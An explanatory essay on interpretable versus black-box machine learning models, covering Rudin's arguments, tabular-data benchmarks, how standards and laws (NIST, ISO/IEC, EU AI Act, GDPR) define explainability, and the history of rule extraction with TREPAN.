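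(share of training examples that *f* gets wrong) + λ × (size of *f*)

The size of a rule list is its number of rules. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule must cut the error by at least one percentage point to be included. Checking every possible list could take longer than the age of the universe, even for a fairly small dataset. CORELS uses theorems to rule out most of these lists, and it found the best one for the Broward County data in under a minute.

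The argument from noise also indicates where simple models are likely to fall short. Image recognition involves little noise of this kind, because a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. Rudin accepts that very complex neural networks dominate there and in language processing. There are exceptions among tabular datasets too. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) write in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* that most real tabular datasets seem to have many good models, but that it is easy to construct cases with very few.

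For images, Rudin proposes a different kind of interpretable model. One network for recognising birds compares parts of a photograph with parts of its training photographs, such as the typical head of a clay-colored sparrow, and adds up the similarities to choose a species. It is about as accurate as the black-box networks it is based on. A person can see which comparisons determined the answer, but it is harder to see why two bird heads get a high similarity score, because the network learned its measure of similarity from data.

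### Recent comparisons on tabular data

Some surveys, such as Mumuni and Mumuni's, still describe a general trade-off in which a more accurate model tends to be less interpretable. Rudin complains that a chart of this trade-off from DARPA, the American defence research agency, had no data behind it and no units on its axes. Several recent studies have measured the gap in accuracy between interpretable and black-box models.

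The black boxes in these studies include gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are programs for building them. A common interpretable rival is the generalised additive model, which learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up their values:

score = f₁(income) + f₂(age) + f₃(debts) + …

Anyone can plot the curves of an additive model and see, for instance, how the score changes with age. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is an additive model that can also include terms for selected pairs of features.

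*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven additive models with seven common machine learning models on twenty datasets, and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability in 68,500 runs. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) compared models on 24 real and 16 synthetic datasets by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) averaged 0.9188, LightGBM 0.9174 and XGBoost 0.9168, although LightGBM was narrowly ahead on the real datasets. Krishnamoorthy's own model, which limits the number of parts a person has to inspect, came within 1.4 points of the boosted trees with 14 to 28 times fewer components.

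A study of screening for heart disease, *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), set a margin of 0.005 in advance for treating two models as equivalent. In the main comparison, the EBM scored 0.8430, CatBoost 0.8439 and TabICL 0.8440. TabICL is a tabular foundation model, a neural network that predicts outcomes for a new table from labelled examples, without further training. The EBM took 0.1 seconds to make predictions for 88,413 people, while TabICL took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor. The EBM's predictions had a correlation of only 0.83 with those of the foundation models, so models with nearly the same overall score can disagree about individual patients.

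Other researchers use foundation models to build interpretable models. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, fit a linear formula to a foundation model's predictions and adjust it for each new case, using similar cases from the training data. The formula then makes the final prediction. Across 386 classification tests, the method trailed the foundation model TabICLv2 by 1.1 percentage points and beat CatBoost in 266. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) presents a method that bases each prediction on training examples a person can inspect. On 55 datasets, this method performed about as well as opaque foundation models.

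For tabular data, the evidence supports Rudin. In these comparisons, a good interpretable model performed about one percentage point worse than a black box, or no worse. These results don't show that any interpretable model will do. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods with one another on 216 datasets. For predicting quantities, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, usually did best. For classification, no method was consistently ahead, and the characteristics of a dataset did not help predict which method would do best. Methods designed to produce sparse models took significantly longer to train.

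Some simple models also cannot represent certain patterns. In the four-feature example, when A1 is 1, the output depends on whether A2 equals A3. A model with one curve per feature would need f₂(0) + f₃(0) and f₂(1) + f₃(1) to be high, and f₂(0) + f₃(1) and f₂(1) + f₃(0) to be low. That is impossible because each pair of sums has the same total. Adding a term for A2 and A3 together would let the model represent the pattern, but the training program has to find the pair. Neither feature is informative on its own, and Krishnamoorthy warns that methods that screen features one at a time would discard both. Krishnamoorthy's method looks for such pairs but does worse when three or more features interact.

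### Which models count as interpretable?

Whether interpretable models match black boxes also depends on which models count as interpretable. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes three senses in which a model can be transparent:

- **Simulatability:** a person can take an input and work through every step of the model's calculation in a reasonable time.
- **Decomposability:** each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning.
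- **Algorithmic transparency:** people understand the training procedure, for instance well enough to prove that it will arrive at a unique solution.

Trees and linear models are not automatically interpretable. A decision tree that asks 20 yes/no questions on every path has 2²⁰ endpoints, more than a million. Nobody can take in the whole tree, although a single prediction needs only 20 tests. Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability may have two forms, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed for one prediction. A linear model with 5,000 features has neither, since it has too many weights to take in and one prediction would take about seven hours at five seconds per multiplication. A compact neural network could be more transparent than either of these models.

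Rudin also accepts some large models if each prediction has a short explanation. A lender's model might list hundreds of grounds for refusal, but any one that applied would be enough to refuse an applicant.

A linear model loses decomposability when its engineered features have no plain meaning. In one case Lipton cites, linear models needed such features to come close to a neural network's performance. Coefficients can mislead even when the features are clear. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model includes indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity.

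Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat the three senses as levels, so a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Under Lipton's definitions, a model can be simulatable without being decomposable, because a person could work through a tiny neural network without knowing what its weights stand for.

Billa and colleagues classify decision trees as simulatable but EBMs as decomposable. A person can understand each curve in an EBM but would struggle to keep dozens of curves and pair tables in mind at once. Much of the evidence that interpretable models match black boxes therefore concerns models that people can inspect piece by piece but not work through as a whole. The coefficients in Eisenberg and colleagues' formula show exactly how each feature contributed to the score, but not how the features influenced the foundation model's choice of similar cases.

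### When is a partial explanation enough?

Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong applies to surrogates. A partial explanation, such as a counterfactual about a refused loan, can be true even though it leaves out almost everything else about the model. Rudin objects to counterfactuals because a bank seldom knows which change, such as saving money or getting a better-paid job, would be easiest for the applicant.

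*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), a reply to Rudin, argues that local explanations may complement a global understanding of a model. It also argues that although human experts suffer from confirmation bias, replacing their explanations with fixed if-then rules would be a mistake. It likewise recommends refining and validating post-hoc explanations rather than abandoning them. But the comparison with people also gives some reason for caution, because Lipton notes that admissions decisions attributed to "leadership" or "originality" have often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

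*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) describes critics who go further than Rudin and hold that an explanation matches a black box's reasoning only by chance. The wolf and husky experiment counts against this view, because LIME highlighted the snow that the researchers had trained the classifier to rely on.

Partial explanations are more useful when the giver and the recipient want the same thing, as when engineers debug their own model. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) considers cases where their interests conflict. It finds that even for standard algorithms on simple datasets, post-hoc explanations are highly ambiguous and there is no way to determine which is right. So a lender could pick the explanation that suited it, and a rejected applicant would have little basis for contesting that explanation. Rudin's warnings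 apply most strongly to disputes like this.

### What do people do with a transparent model?

Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) questions whether there is an important black box problem. It argues that "interpretability" and related terms lack precise meanings when applied to algorithms, which makes them hard to use in solving the problems that led people to ask for interpretability. A hospital, for example, may really need a model that works on new patients or helps doctors decide. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* holds that opacity in medical AI matters insofar as it threatens these two purposes. Testing can sometimes serve them without anyone interpreting the model.

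But testing can miss problems. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real because hospitals treated these patients more aggressively. Tests on the same records would have confirmed it, but a hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care might have withheld the treatment that kept patients with asthma alive. Someone who could read the model might have noticed the problem.

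In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether transparency helps ordinary users. They recruited 3,800 people online for four experiments and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that used either two or eight features. Some saw the model's coefficients, such as $350,000 per bathroom, while others saw a black box. Everyone saw the same apartments and nearly all the same predictions.

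In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box. On ordinary apartments, participants would on average have done better by accepting the model's price.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high. People who saw the coefficients stayed closer to this prediction than people who did not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, closely replicated these results.

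In the third experiment, 999 people gave their own estimate before seeing the model and could then revise it. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the model's prediction:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.1 million and settles on $1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. Weight of advice did not differ significantly between the two-feature transparent model and the eight-feature black box. This time, seeing the coefficients did not make people worse at correcting the model's errors, possibly because they had already considered each apartment on their own.

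The fourth experiment tested whether people overlook odd cases when they have too much information to take in. Among 800 participants, those who saw coefficients were again worse at correcting the model, but the difference essentially disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual mix of bedrooms and bathrooms.

These experiments do not directly test Rudin's claim. No participant saw a black box with an explanation, and the black box was itself a linear model with its coefficients hidden. The participants were also laypeople doing a single kind of task. The results do show that transparency can help people predict a model's output without helping them use the model well. Transparency hindered some participants, but it helped the researchers find a fault in the model. They chose the three-bathroom apartment because the coefficients showed that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms.

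People's opinions of a model can't replace such tests. Sokol and Flach cite user studies in which participants regarded a neural network with SHAP explanations as explainable, which seems to conflict with Rudin's position. But in the first apartment experiment, people reported more confidence in the two-feature transparent model than in the eight-feature black box, yet followed both models' predictions equally closely.

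### Who should have to show that a black box is necessary?

Rudin suggests two rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter one would forbid a black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder one would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

The stricter rule would need an agreed test of which models are interpretable, and the same model can be interpretable in one of Lipton's three senses but not in another. The milder rule is easier to defend on the evidence. The reports would often show that a black box offers little or no gain on loan and patient records, and they would show how much less accurate an interpretable model is on images and text. However, organisations would have to try several interpretable methods, since no single one is reliably the best at classification.

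## What do standards and laws mean by the two words?

Standards bodies and lawmakers also disagree about what the two words mean. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses "explainability" for how a system produced an output and "interpretability" for what the output means to the person using it. The international standards organisations ISO and IEC mostly use "explainability" for both meanings. The European Union's AI Act defines neither word but lists what companies must tell the people who use a high-risk system or are affected by its decisions.

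### NIST on mechanism and meaning

*Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for NIST, defines an explanation as an accurate description of the mechanism that led to an output. An interpretation relates the output to the system's purpose and to the user's goals, values and preferences. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation might be that the computer detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

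The distinction comes from fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological account of memory and decision-making in which people store the same information in several forms. A verbatim representation keeps the detail, such as a 6.1342% chance of rain, while a gist keeps the meaning, such as "essentially no chance of rain". People form the two in parallel rather than deriving the gist from the detail. According to the theory, when making a decision they prefer the least precise representation that still lets them tell their options apart.

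Understanding a gist can require a lot of knowledge. Broniatowski imagines several programs for detecting malicious online accounts, tested on equal numbers of malicious and harmless ones. One is right 52.4% of the time, which a computer scientist would recognize as essentially no better than tossing a coin. Another is right only 26.7% of the time. A novice would rank it last, but an expert would notice that reversing its answers would make it right 73.3% of the time.

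Several lines of research support the theory. In memory experiments, people can recognise both the gist and the exact details of what they saw, but prefer to base decisions on the gist. In their own fields, experts rely on gist more than novices do. NASA engineers, for example, sort decisions about cargo launches into "costly" and "costless". People also differ in how well they handle detail. Those with stronger mathematical skills make better sense of percentages and fractions. One study found that users with a computer science background were more likely to find a system useful and trustworthy if they understood how it worked. Broniatowski concludes that no single measure of explainability or interpretability can suit everyone.

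This research gives good reason to doubt that a detailed account of a model is enough for a person to decide what to do. The evidence is less direct for AI, because much of the research concerns memory, medicine and risky choices. Broniatowski also cites only preliminary data for the claim that interpretation and explanation are separate processes. Psychology cannot settle which word should name which kind of account.

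### A refused loan, explained and interpreted

Suppose a bank estimates the probability that an applicant will repay a loan. It first computes a score:

*z* = 1.2 + 0.3 × (years of credit history) − 0.7 × (recent late payments) − 2 × (debt as a share of income)

It then converts the score into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), and lends if the result is at least 80%. One applicant has a credit history of one year, one late payment and debts equal to 40% of income. The score is 1.2 + 0.3 − 0.7 − 0.8 = 0, which gives a probability of 50%, so the bank refuses.

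That calculation is an explanation in Broniatowski's sense. Anyone with the formula can repeat it, and an engineer could use it to find a mistake. An interpretation would be that the bank considers the loan too risky, mainly because it has too little evidence of how the applicant handles credit, and that the applicant should build a longer credit record before reapplying. With six years of history and nothing else changed, the probability would be 82%. Without the late payment it would be 67%, and without any debt 69%, so neither change would be enough alone.

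Researchers in mechanistic interpretability would use the two words in almost the opposite way to NIST, because for them interpretability concerns a model's inner workings. The physicists Gambhir and colleagues would too, since they call a model explainable once someone has connected its workings with existing scientific knowledge. The reversal is not exact, because NIST is concerned with the user's purposes rather than scientific knowledge.

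In NIST's usage, much of what Rudin calls interpretability is explainability. Broniatowski accepts that a simple model lets data scientists see how it works, but doubts that a list of rules gives other users enough context to apply their own goals and values.

Reasons are harder to classify than mechanisms or meanings. In Broniatowski's example of a rejected rental application, the applicant's lack of a rental history is part of the interpretation. But it also appears in the causal explanation a human landlord might give: "Your application was rejected because you don't have a rental history." The same statement can describe what caused the output and show the applicant what to do about it.

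### NIST's framework and its four principles

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI, distinguishes between the two words. It defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" and interpretability as "the meaning of AI systems' output in the context of their designed functional purposes". It also adds a third property, transparency, and matches each property to a question. Transparency can answer "what happened" in the system, explainability "how" it reached a decision, and interpretability "why" it did so and what this means to the user.

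The difficulty with reasons also applies to the word "why". If the refused applicant asks why, "your credit history is too short" is a natural answer, which the framework would count under interpretability. But the answer is true only if the length of the history actually lowered the score, which is a fact about the mechanism.

NIST is now revising the framework. In a July 2025 plan, the White House told it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The two definitions don't involve any of these subjects, and version 1.0 remains in place until the new version is ready.

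A second NIST report uses "explanation" more broadly. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, define it as the evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process, which could cover both accounts of the refused loan. Broniatowski is one of the co-authors, and only five months separate the two reports. The four principles are:

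- **Explanation:** the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful:** the intended recipients can understand the explanation.
- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output or the system's process.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is sufficiently confident in its output.

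The first principle sets no standard of quality, so a false and baffling explanation would satisfy it. The second and third require explanations to be understandable and accurate. The fourth concerns when a system should answer. A bird classifier, for instance, should report that it cannot find a bird in a picture of an apple.

Explanation accuracy is separate from decision accuracy, which is whether the system's answer is right. Phillips and colleagues link explanation accuracy to research on fidelity, the match between an explanation and the model's behaviour, but they do not choose a measure. They want the measure to be flexible because a short explanation for a customer has to leave out details that an engineer would need.

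They also compare AI systems with people and conclude that people's explanations of their own judgments are largely unreliable. A bank that replaced its model with a loan officer might therefore get explanations that are easier to understand but no more accurate.

### ISO and IEC

ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for general AI vocabulary (ISO/IEC, 2022), defines explainability as the property of an AI system to express the important factors influencing its results in a way that humans can understand. Its chapter on trustworthiness has a clause on explainability but none on interpretability. The 2022 edition is still current, but ISO/IEC are developing two amendments.

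The technical specification TS 6254, published in September 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025), defines explainability as the property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". According to a note, explainability methods include those that enable interpretations as well as those that produce explanations. The introduction describes the field's terminology as inconsistent and adopts "explainability" as an umbrella term, so that companies can use the document whichever word a regulation contains.

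The 2022 standard requires the system to express the factors behind a result, while the 2025 specification requires that the audience be able to comprehend the reasons. A short decision tree would allow this without expressing anything further.

A draft of ISO/IEC TS 6254 also separates explanation from interpretation, but not in the way NIST does. It defines an explanation as the result of expressing a reason in a way that humans can understand, and an interpretation as the result of a human understanding one. This is close to Zhong's distinction between giving and reading meaning.

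The draft allows an explanation to give either of two kinds of reason. A rationale is information the system based its decision on. A justification is information that would be sufficient to choose that decision, whether or not it affected the system. Some accounts that Miller would call only justifications therefore count as explanations under the draft. An account that cited factors the system ignored would fail NIST's principle of explanation accuracy.

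The draft has a separate term, "behavioural accuracy", for the agreement between the outcomes an explanation leads to and the decisions the system actually makes. This is close to fidelity, but the definition sets no minimum level of agreement. The draft also uses "intrinsic interpretability" to describe a model that holds its criteria and decision process in an understandable form. Here, as for Rudin, interpretability concerns how the model works, not what its output means.

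### The EU AI Act

Most of the duties in the AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, concern high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires providers, the companies that develop such systems or have them developed, to make the systems' operation transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as a bank. The provider must supply correct, complete and clear instructions. Where applicable, these must describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, and include whatever information deployers need to interpret that output.

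"Interpret" here is close to NIST's sense. The bank's staff need to know what a repayment probability of 50% means and how they can properly use it. A provider might be able to tell them this without disclosing the formula. The instructions must also state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, but Article 13 doesn't require a comparable figure for explanations.

Article 86 lets people demand an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on the output of a high-risk AI system. It covers most kinds of high-risk system listed in the Act's third annex, and applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain, clearly and meaningfully, what role the system played in the procedure and what the main elements of the decision were. The explanation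 must cover the decision and not just the model's output, so if a bank's loan officer overruled the model, the bank would have to explain that too. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

Both articles were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the requirements for high-risk systems, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed on new dates in May 2026. Under that agreement, Article 13 applies from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter and keeps its original date. But it depends on which systems count as high-risk, and the rules for classifying them are among those postponed, so lawyers could dispute how much legal effect it has before December 2027.

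### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gave people in the EU a related right. When a company makes a significant decision about someone by purely automated means, Article 15 entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated them insufficiently creditworthy.

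The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that telling the person how far different data would have led to a different result might be enough.

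The refused loan shows that the Court's test does not correspond to either of NIST's two terms. Sending the applicant the formula and its coefficients would give them an explanation in Broniatowski's sense, but would probably fail the Court's test. Only advising them to build up a longer credit record might fail too, since it does not describe how the bank used their data. A letter that named the three factors and said that six years of history would have changed the result would come much closer to passing. The statement about six years is a counterfactual of the kind Wachter and colleagues proposed.

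The Court also held that a company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the person's right. National law cannot set a blanket rule that exempts trade secrets from disclosure.

### Truth without a threshold

American law on credit is explicit that the stated reasons must be true. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to disclose the principal reasons for a refusal and, as Broniatowski quotes it, to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The texts compare as follows:

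| Text | What it asks for | Must the account be true of the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Broniatowski | Mechanism (explainability) and meaning (interpretability) | Yes, for explanations |
| NIST's risk framework | Mechanism and meaning | The two definitions do not mention it |
| Phillips and colleagues | Reasons or process, in a form recipients understand | Yes, under explanation accuracy |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Reasons | Not always, since the draft allows justifications |
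| AI Act, Article 13 | Chiefly the meaning of the output | The instructions must be correct |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main reasons for the decision | Not stated |
| GDPR, Article 15, after *Dun & Bradstreet* | Procedure and principles, in intelligible form | Yes, those "actually applied" |
| Regulation B | Principal reasons | Yes, factors "actually considered" |

None of these definitions, principles or legal provisions sets a numerical minimum for fidelity. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the framework chapter that contains its definitions, leaves the metrics and their thresholds to human judgment.

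The lack of a threshold matters more for some explanations than for others. An authority could check whether the bank's statement about six years of credit history was true by entering the new value and running the model. If the bank instead described its principles with a surrogate that matched the model in 95% of cases, the authority would have to decide whether 95% was enough and which cases to count.

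## Where do the five properties for comparing explanation methods come from?

Researchers can compare explanation methods by five properties: expressive power, translucency, portability, algorithmic complexity and fidelity. The list goes back to *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995), which compared ways of extracting rules from neural networks. Several of the terms have changed meaning since then, and fidelity was originally only one part of a broader property, the quality of the rules.

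### Rules from neural networks

Rule extraction produces readable rules that imitate a trained network. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, date the first such method to 1988 and describe many papers in the following decade. Andrews and colleagues thought neural networks might never realise their full potential without a way to explain them. Their survey introduced a taxonomy for comparing the methods, which later researchers call ADT after the authors' initials. *The truth is in there* (1997) describes a "proliferation" of techniques and calls a rigorous taxonomy essential for spreading the field's ideas systematically.

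Jacobsson (2006), in *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, restates the five criteria:

- Expressive power is the type of rule a method produces. For example, some methods give exact conditions such as "income below £20,000", while others use fuzzy ones such as "low income".
- Translucency is how far a method looks inside the network. Decompositional methods derive rules for individual units and combine them, whereas pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box.
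- Portability is how many of the available network architectures a method can handle.
- Rule quality covers accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility.
- Algorithmic complexity is the computation a method needs.

Suppose a bank extracts rules from a network that predicts whether applicants will repay a loan. The rules are accurate if they correctly predict whether new applicants repay, and they have high fidelity if they give the same answers as the network. They are consistent if the bank would get equivalent rules from another network trained on the same task. Comprehensibility is how easy the rules are to read, and researchers often estimated it by counting the rules.

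Portability was a practical concern because some methods worked only on networks built or trained in a special way. Duch describes several in *Neural methods of knowledge extraction*. RULEX needs a network made of a special kind of unit, with some weights kept fixed during training. BRAINNE adds as many inputs to a network as it has outputs and then retrains it. Neither method would have worked on an ordinary finished network as it stood. Duch's summary of the 1995 criteria lists "specialized network training schemes" where Jacobsson lists portability.

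### Recurrent networks

*Truth will come to light* (Tickle, Andrews and colleagues, 1998) extended the taxonomy to more kinds of network and more forms of explanation. One addition was the recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries an internal state from each step to the next. Researchers usually explain such a network with a finite state machine, which has a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. For a network that reads a borrower's payment record month by month, the states might be "no recent missed payment", "missed the last payment" and "missed two in a row".

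Jacobsson, who first published this survey of methods for recurrent networks in 2005, found that much of the taxonomy did little to distinguish them. Almost all produced finite state machines, all but one analysed groups of units inside the network, and their portability was probably much the same. Jacobsson therefore sorted them mainly by other features, such as how each method divides the network's continuous internal states into a finite number of groups.

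Algorithmic complexity was also hard to use, because authors seldom analysed it. Jacobsson notes that the running time of a method for recurrent networks can depend on the size of the network, the number of possible input symbols and how finely the method divides the internal states.

### From network architectures to any model

Robnik-Šikonja and Štrumbelj (2014), in *Explaining Predictive Model Decisions*, used the same terms for methods that can explain any type of classification model. They recommend Jacobsson's survey, and their glossary follows its wording closely. Jacobsson defines portability as how well a technique "covers the set of available ANN architectures" (ANN means artificial neural network), while the 2014 glossary defines it as how well a technique "covers the set of available models". A method that worked on every neural network but on no other type of model would be as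 portable as possible by Jacobsson's definition, but not by the 2014 one, which also counts models such as decision trees and linear models.

Their definition of expressive power changed less. It still lists the four classes that Jacobsson took from Tickle and colleagues: if-then rules, unconventional logics such as fuzzy logic, first-order logic (which adds variables and words like "all" and "some") and finite state machines. Robnik-Šikonja and Štrumbelj's own methods produce feature attributions, which don't fit any of these classes.

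Molnar's textbook defines expressive power more broadly, as the "language" or structure of the explanations a method can generate. This could be if-then rules, decision trees, a weighted sum, natural language "or something else". The definition appears in the current version of the relevant chapter, *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*. *Properties of Explanations*, an earlier version, draws on a 2018 chapter by Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Marko Bohanec about methods that alter a model's inputs and observe the effect.

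The broader definition covers LIME and SHAP, but it makes expressive power harder to rank. First-order logic is clearly more expressive than simple if-then rules, because it can state everything they can and more. A decision tree, a weighted sum and a paragraph of prose have no such obvious order.

Rule extraction researchers still use the older meaning of portability. El Mekkaoui and colleagues define it as portability across network architectures and training regimes. They compare it in one place to the modern distinction between inherent and post-hoc interpretability, and in another to the distinction between model-agnostic and model-specific methods. Both comparisons are partly right, because a portable method in the older sense had to work on different architectures and had to do so without special training.

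### Properties of methods and properties of explanations

Jacobsson had noticed that rule quality differs from the other four criteria because it concerns the extracted rules, not the algorithm that extracts them. Molnar divides the list the same way. He treats expressive power, translucency, portability and algorithmic complexity as properties of explanation methods. The four parts of rule quality, including fidelity, become separate properties of individual explanations, and he adds five more.

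LIME always explains a prediction with a weighted sum and doesn't need access to the model's internals, so its expressive power and translucency are the same for every loan applicant. Its fidelity can vary, because the sum may match the model closely for one applicant and poorly for the next. To say that a method has high fidelity, a researcher has to measure the fidelity of many of its explanations and report an average or a range.

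Three other parts of rule quality also changed once researchers treated them separately:

- Consistency counted as a virtue in 1995, but Molnar points out that it is sometimes undesirable. Because of the Rashomon effect, two models can make similar predictions from different features, and a method that explained both in the same way would be wrong about at least one of them.
- Accuracy, according to Molnar, matters most when people use the explanation in place of the model to make predictions. If they only want to know what the model does, fidelity is enough. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, had already argued that using a network to find good rules and using rules to understand a network are different goals, which call for different measures of quality.
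- Comprehensibility now means how well people understand an explanation. Molnar calls it "the elephant in the room" because it is extremely important but difficult to define and measure. Researchers can still count rules or features, but they can also test how well people predict the model's behaviour after reading the explanation.

### How TREPAN builds a tree

Craven and Shavlik's program TREPAN, which imitates a network with a decision tree, dates from the same year as the taxonomy. It first runs the network on the training examples and replaces their original labels with the network's predictions. The tree therefore learns to reproduce those predictions, right or wrong.

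TREPAN also makes up new inputs and queries the network about them. It draws each feature's value separately, according to how often that value occurs in the training data, so some queries combine values that never occurred together there. For example, if A4 always equaled A3 in the training data for the four-feature model, TREPAN would still generate inputs in which they differ, and the network's outputs would show which of the two it uses. Some queries may be unrealistic, though, such as a 20-year-old applicant with 30 years of credit history.

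Most tree-building programs of the time finished one branch before starting the next. TREPAN instead gives each place *n* where the tree could grow a score, and extends the one that scores highest:

*f*(*n*) = reach(*n*) × (1 − fidelity(*n*))

Here reach(*n*) is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at *n*, and fidelity(*n*) is the share of those for which the tree already agrees with the network. The score is therefore the share of all inputs that arrive at *n* and for which the tree disagrees with the network. Suppose 40% of inputs arrive at one place, where the tree agrees with the network 95% of the time. Its score is 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. If 10% arrive at another place, where agreement is 70%, the score is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. TREPAN would extend the tree at the second place first, even though fewer inputs arrive there.

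TREPAN then chooses a test. An ordinary tree-building program has less data to go on as the tree gets deeper. With about 270 patient records, three even splits would leave only about 34 in each branch. TREPAN can query the network for more examples, and in the experiments it considered at least 1,000 before choosing each test.

The tests can be *m*-of-*n* tests, which are satisfied when at least *m* out of *n* conditions hold. A bank's tree might test whether at least two of these three conditions hold: the applicant has missed a payment, has large debts or has a short credit history. A tree restricted to one condition per test would need several tests to express this. Craven and Shavlik had earlier found that methods limited to rules of the form "if this and this and this" typically produced rule sets far too complex to understand.

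In the four-feature model, the output is 1 when A1 is 1 and A2 equals A3. Once A1 is known to be 1, testing any other single feature doesn't help, because half of the outputs are 1 whatever its value. Testing whether at least one of A2 and A3 is 1 does help. If neither is, the output is always 1, and otherwise it is 1 in a third of cases. A further test for whether both are 1 completes the tree, which has three tests instead of the four in the ordinary tree.

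TREPAN looks for such combinations by starting with the best single condition and adding others one at a time. It could find this one if it started from A2 or A3. But all three remaining features look equally useless on their own, so chance variation in the sample might make it start from A4, and adding A2 or A3 to A4 would not improve the test.

TREPAN stops extending a branch when there is high statistical confidence that the network gives the same answer for nearly all inputs on that branch. In the experiments, the threshold was 95% confidence that this held for at least 95% of those inputs. Users can also limit the number of tests in the tree, which keeps it readable but may lower its fidelity. Craven and Shavlik set the limit at 15.

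### TREPAN's results in 1995

Craven and Shavlik tried TREPAN on four datasets. One contained records of heart patients, and another contained the votes of members of the US Congress. The other two involved DNA, where the task was to recognise promoters (stretches that help switch genes on) or regions that code for proteins. The networks were small, with at most 40 units in a single hidden layer. For comparison, a standard program called C4.5 learned trees directly from the data:

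| Dataset | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Tests in TREPAN's tree | Tests in C4.5's tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 11.8 | 17.5 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 9.2 | 11.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 10.0 | 155.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 11.2 | 20.1 |

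The figures are averages over several runs, each tested on examples held back from training. TREPAN's trees were less accurate than the networks but more accurate than C4.5's trees on every dataset, although the difference from C4.5 was not statistically significant on the promoters dataset. On heart disease, the tree trained to imitate the network was almost 11 percentage points more accurate than the one learned directly from patient records.

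The m-of-n tests alone do not explain this advantage. ID2-of-3, a program that uses such tests but learns directly from the data, reached only 74.6% on heart disease. TREPAN probably benefited from training on the network's answers, which are free of the noise in the original labels and available in any quantity.

C4.5 was a common choice in 1995, but researchers now have much better interpretable models for tabular data. These results therefore don't show that people today should train a network first and extract a tree from it.

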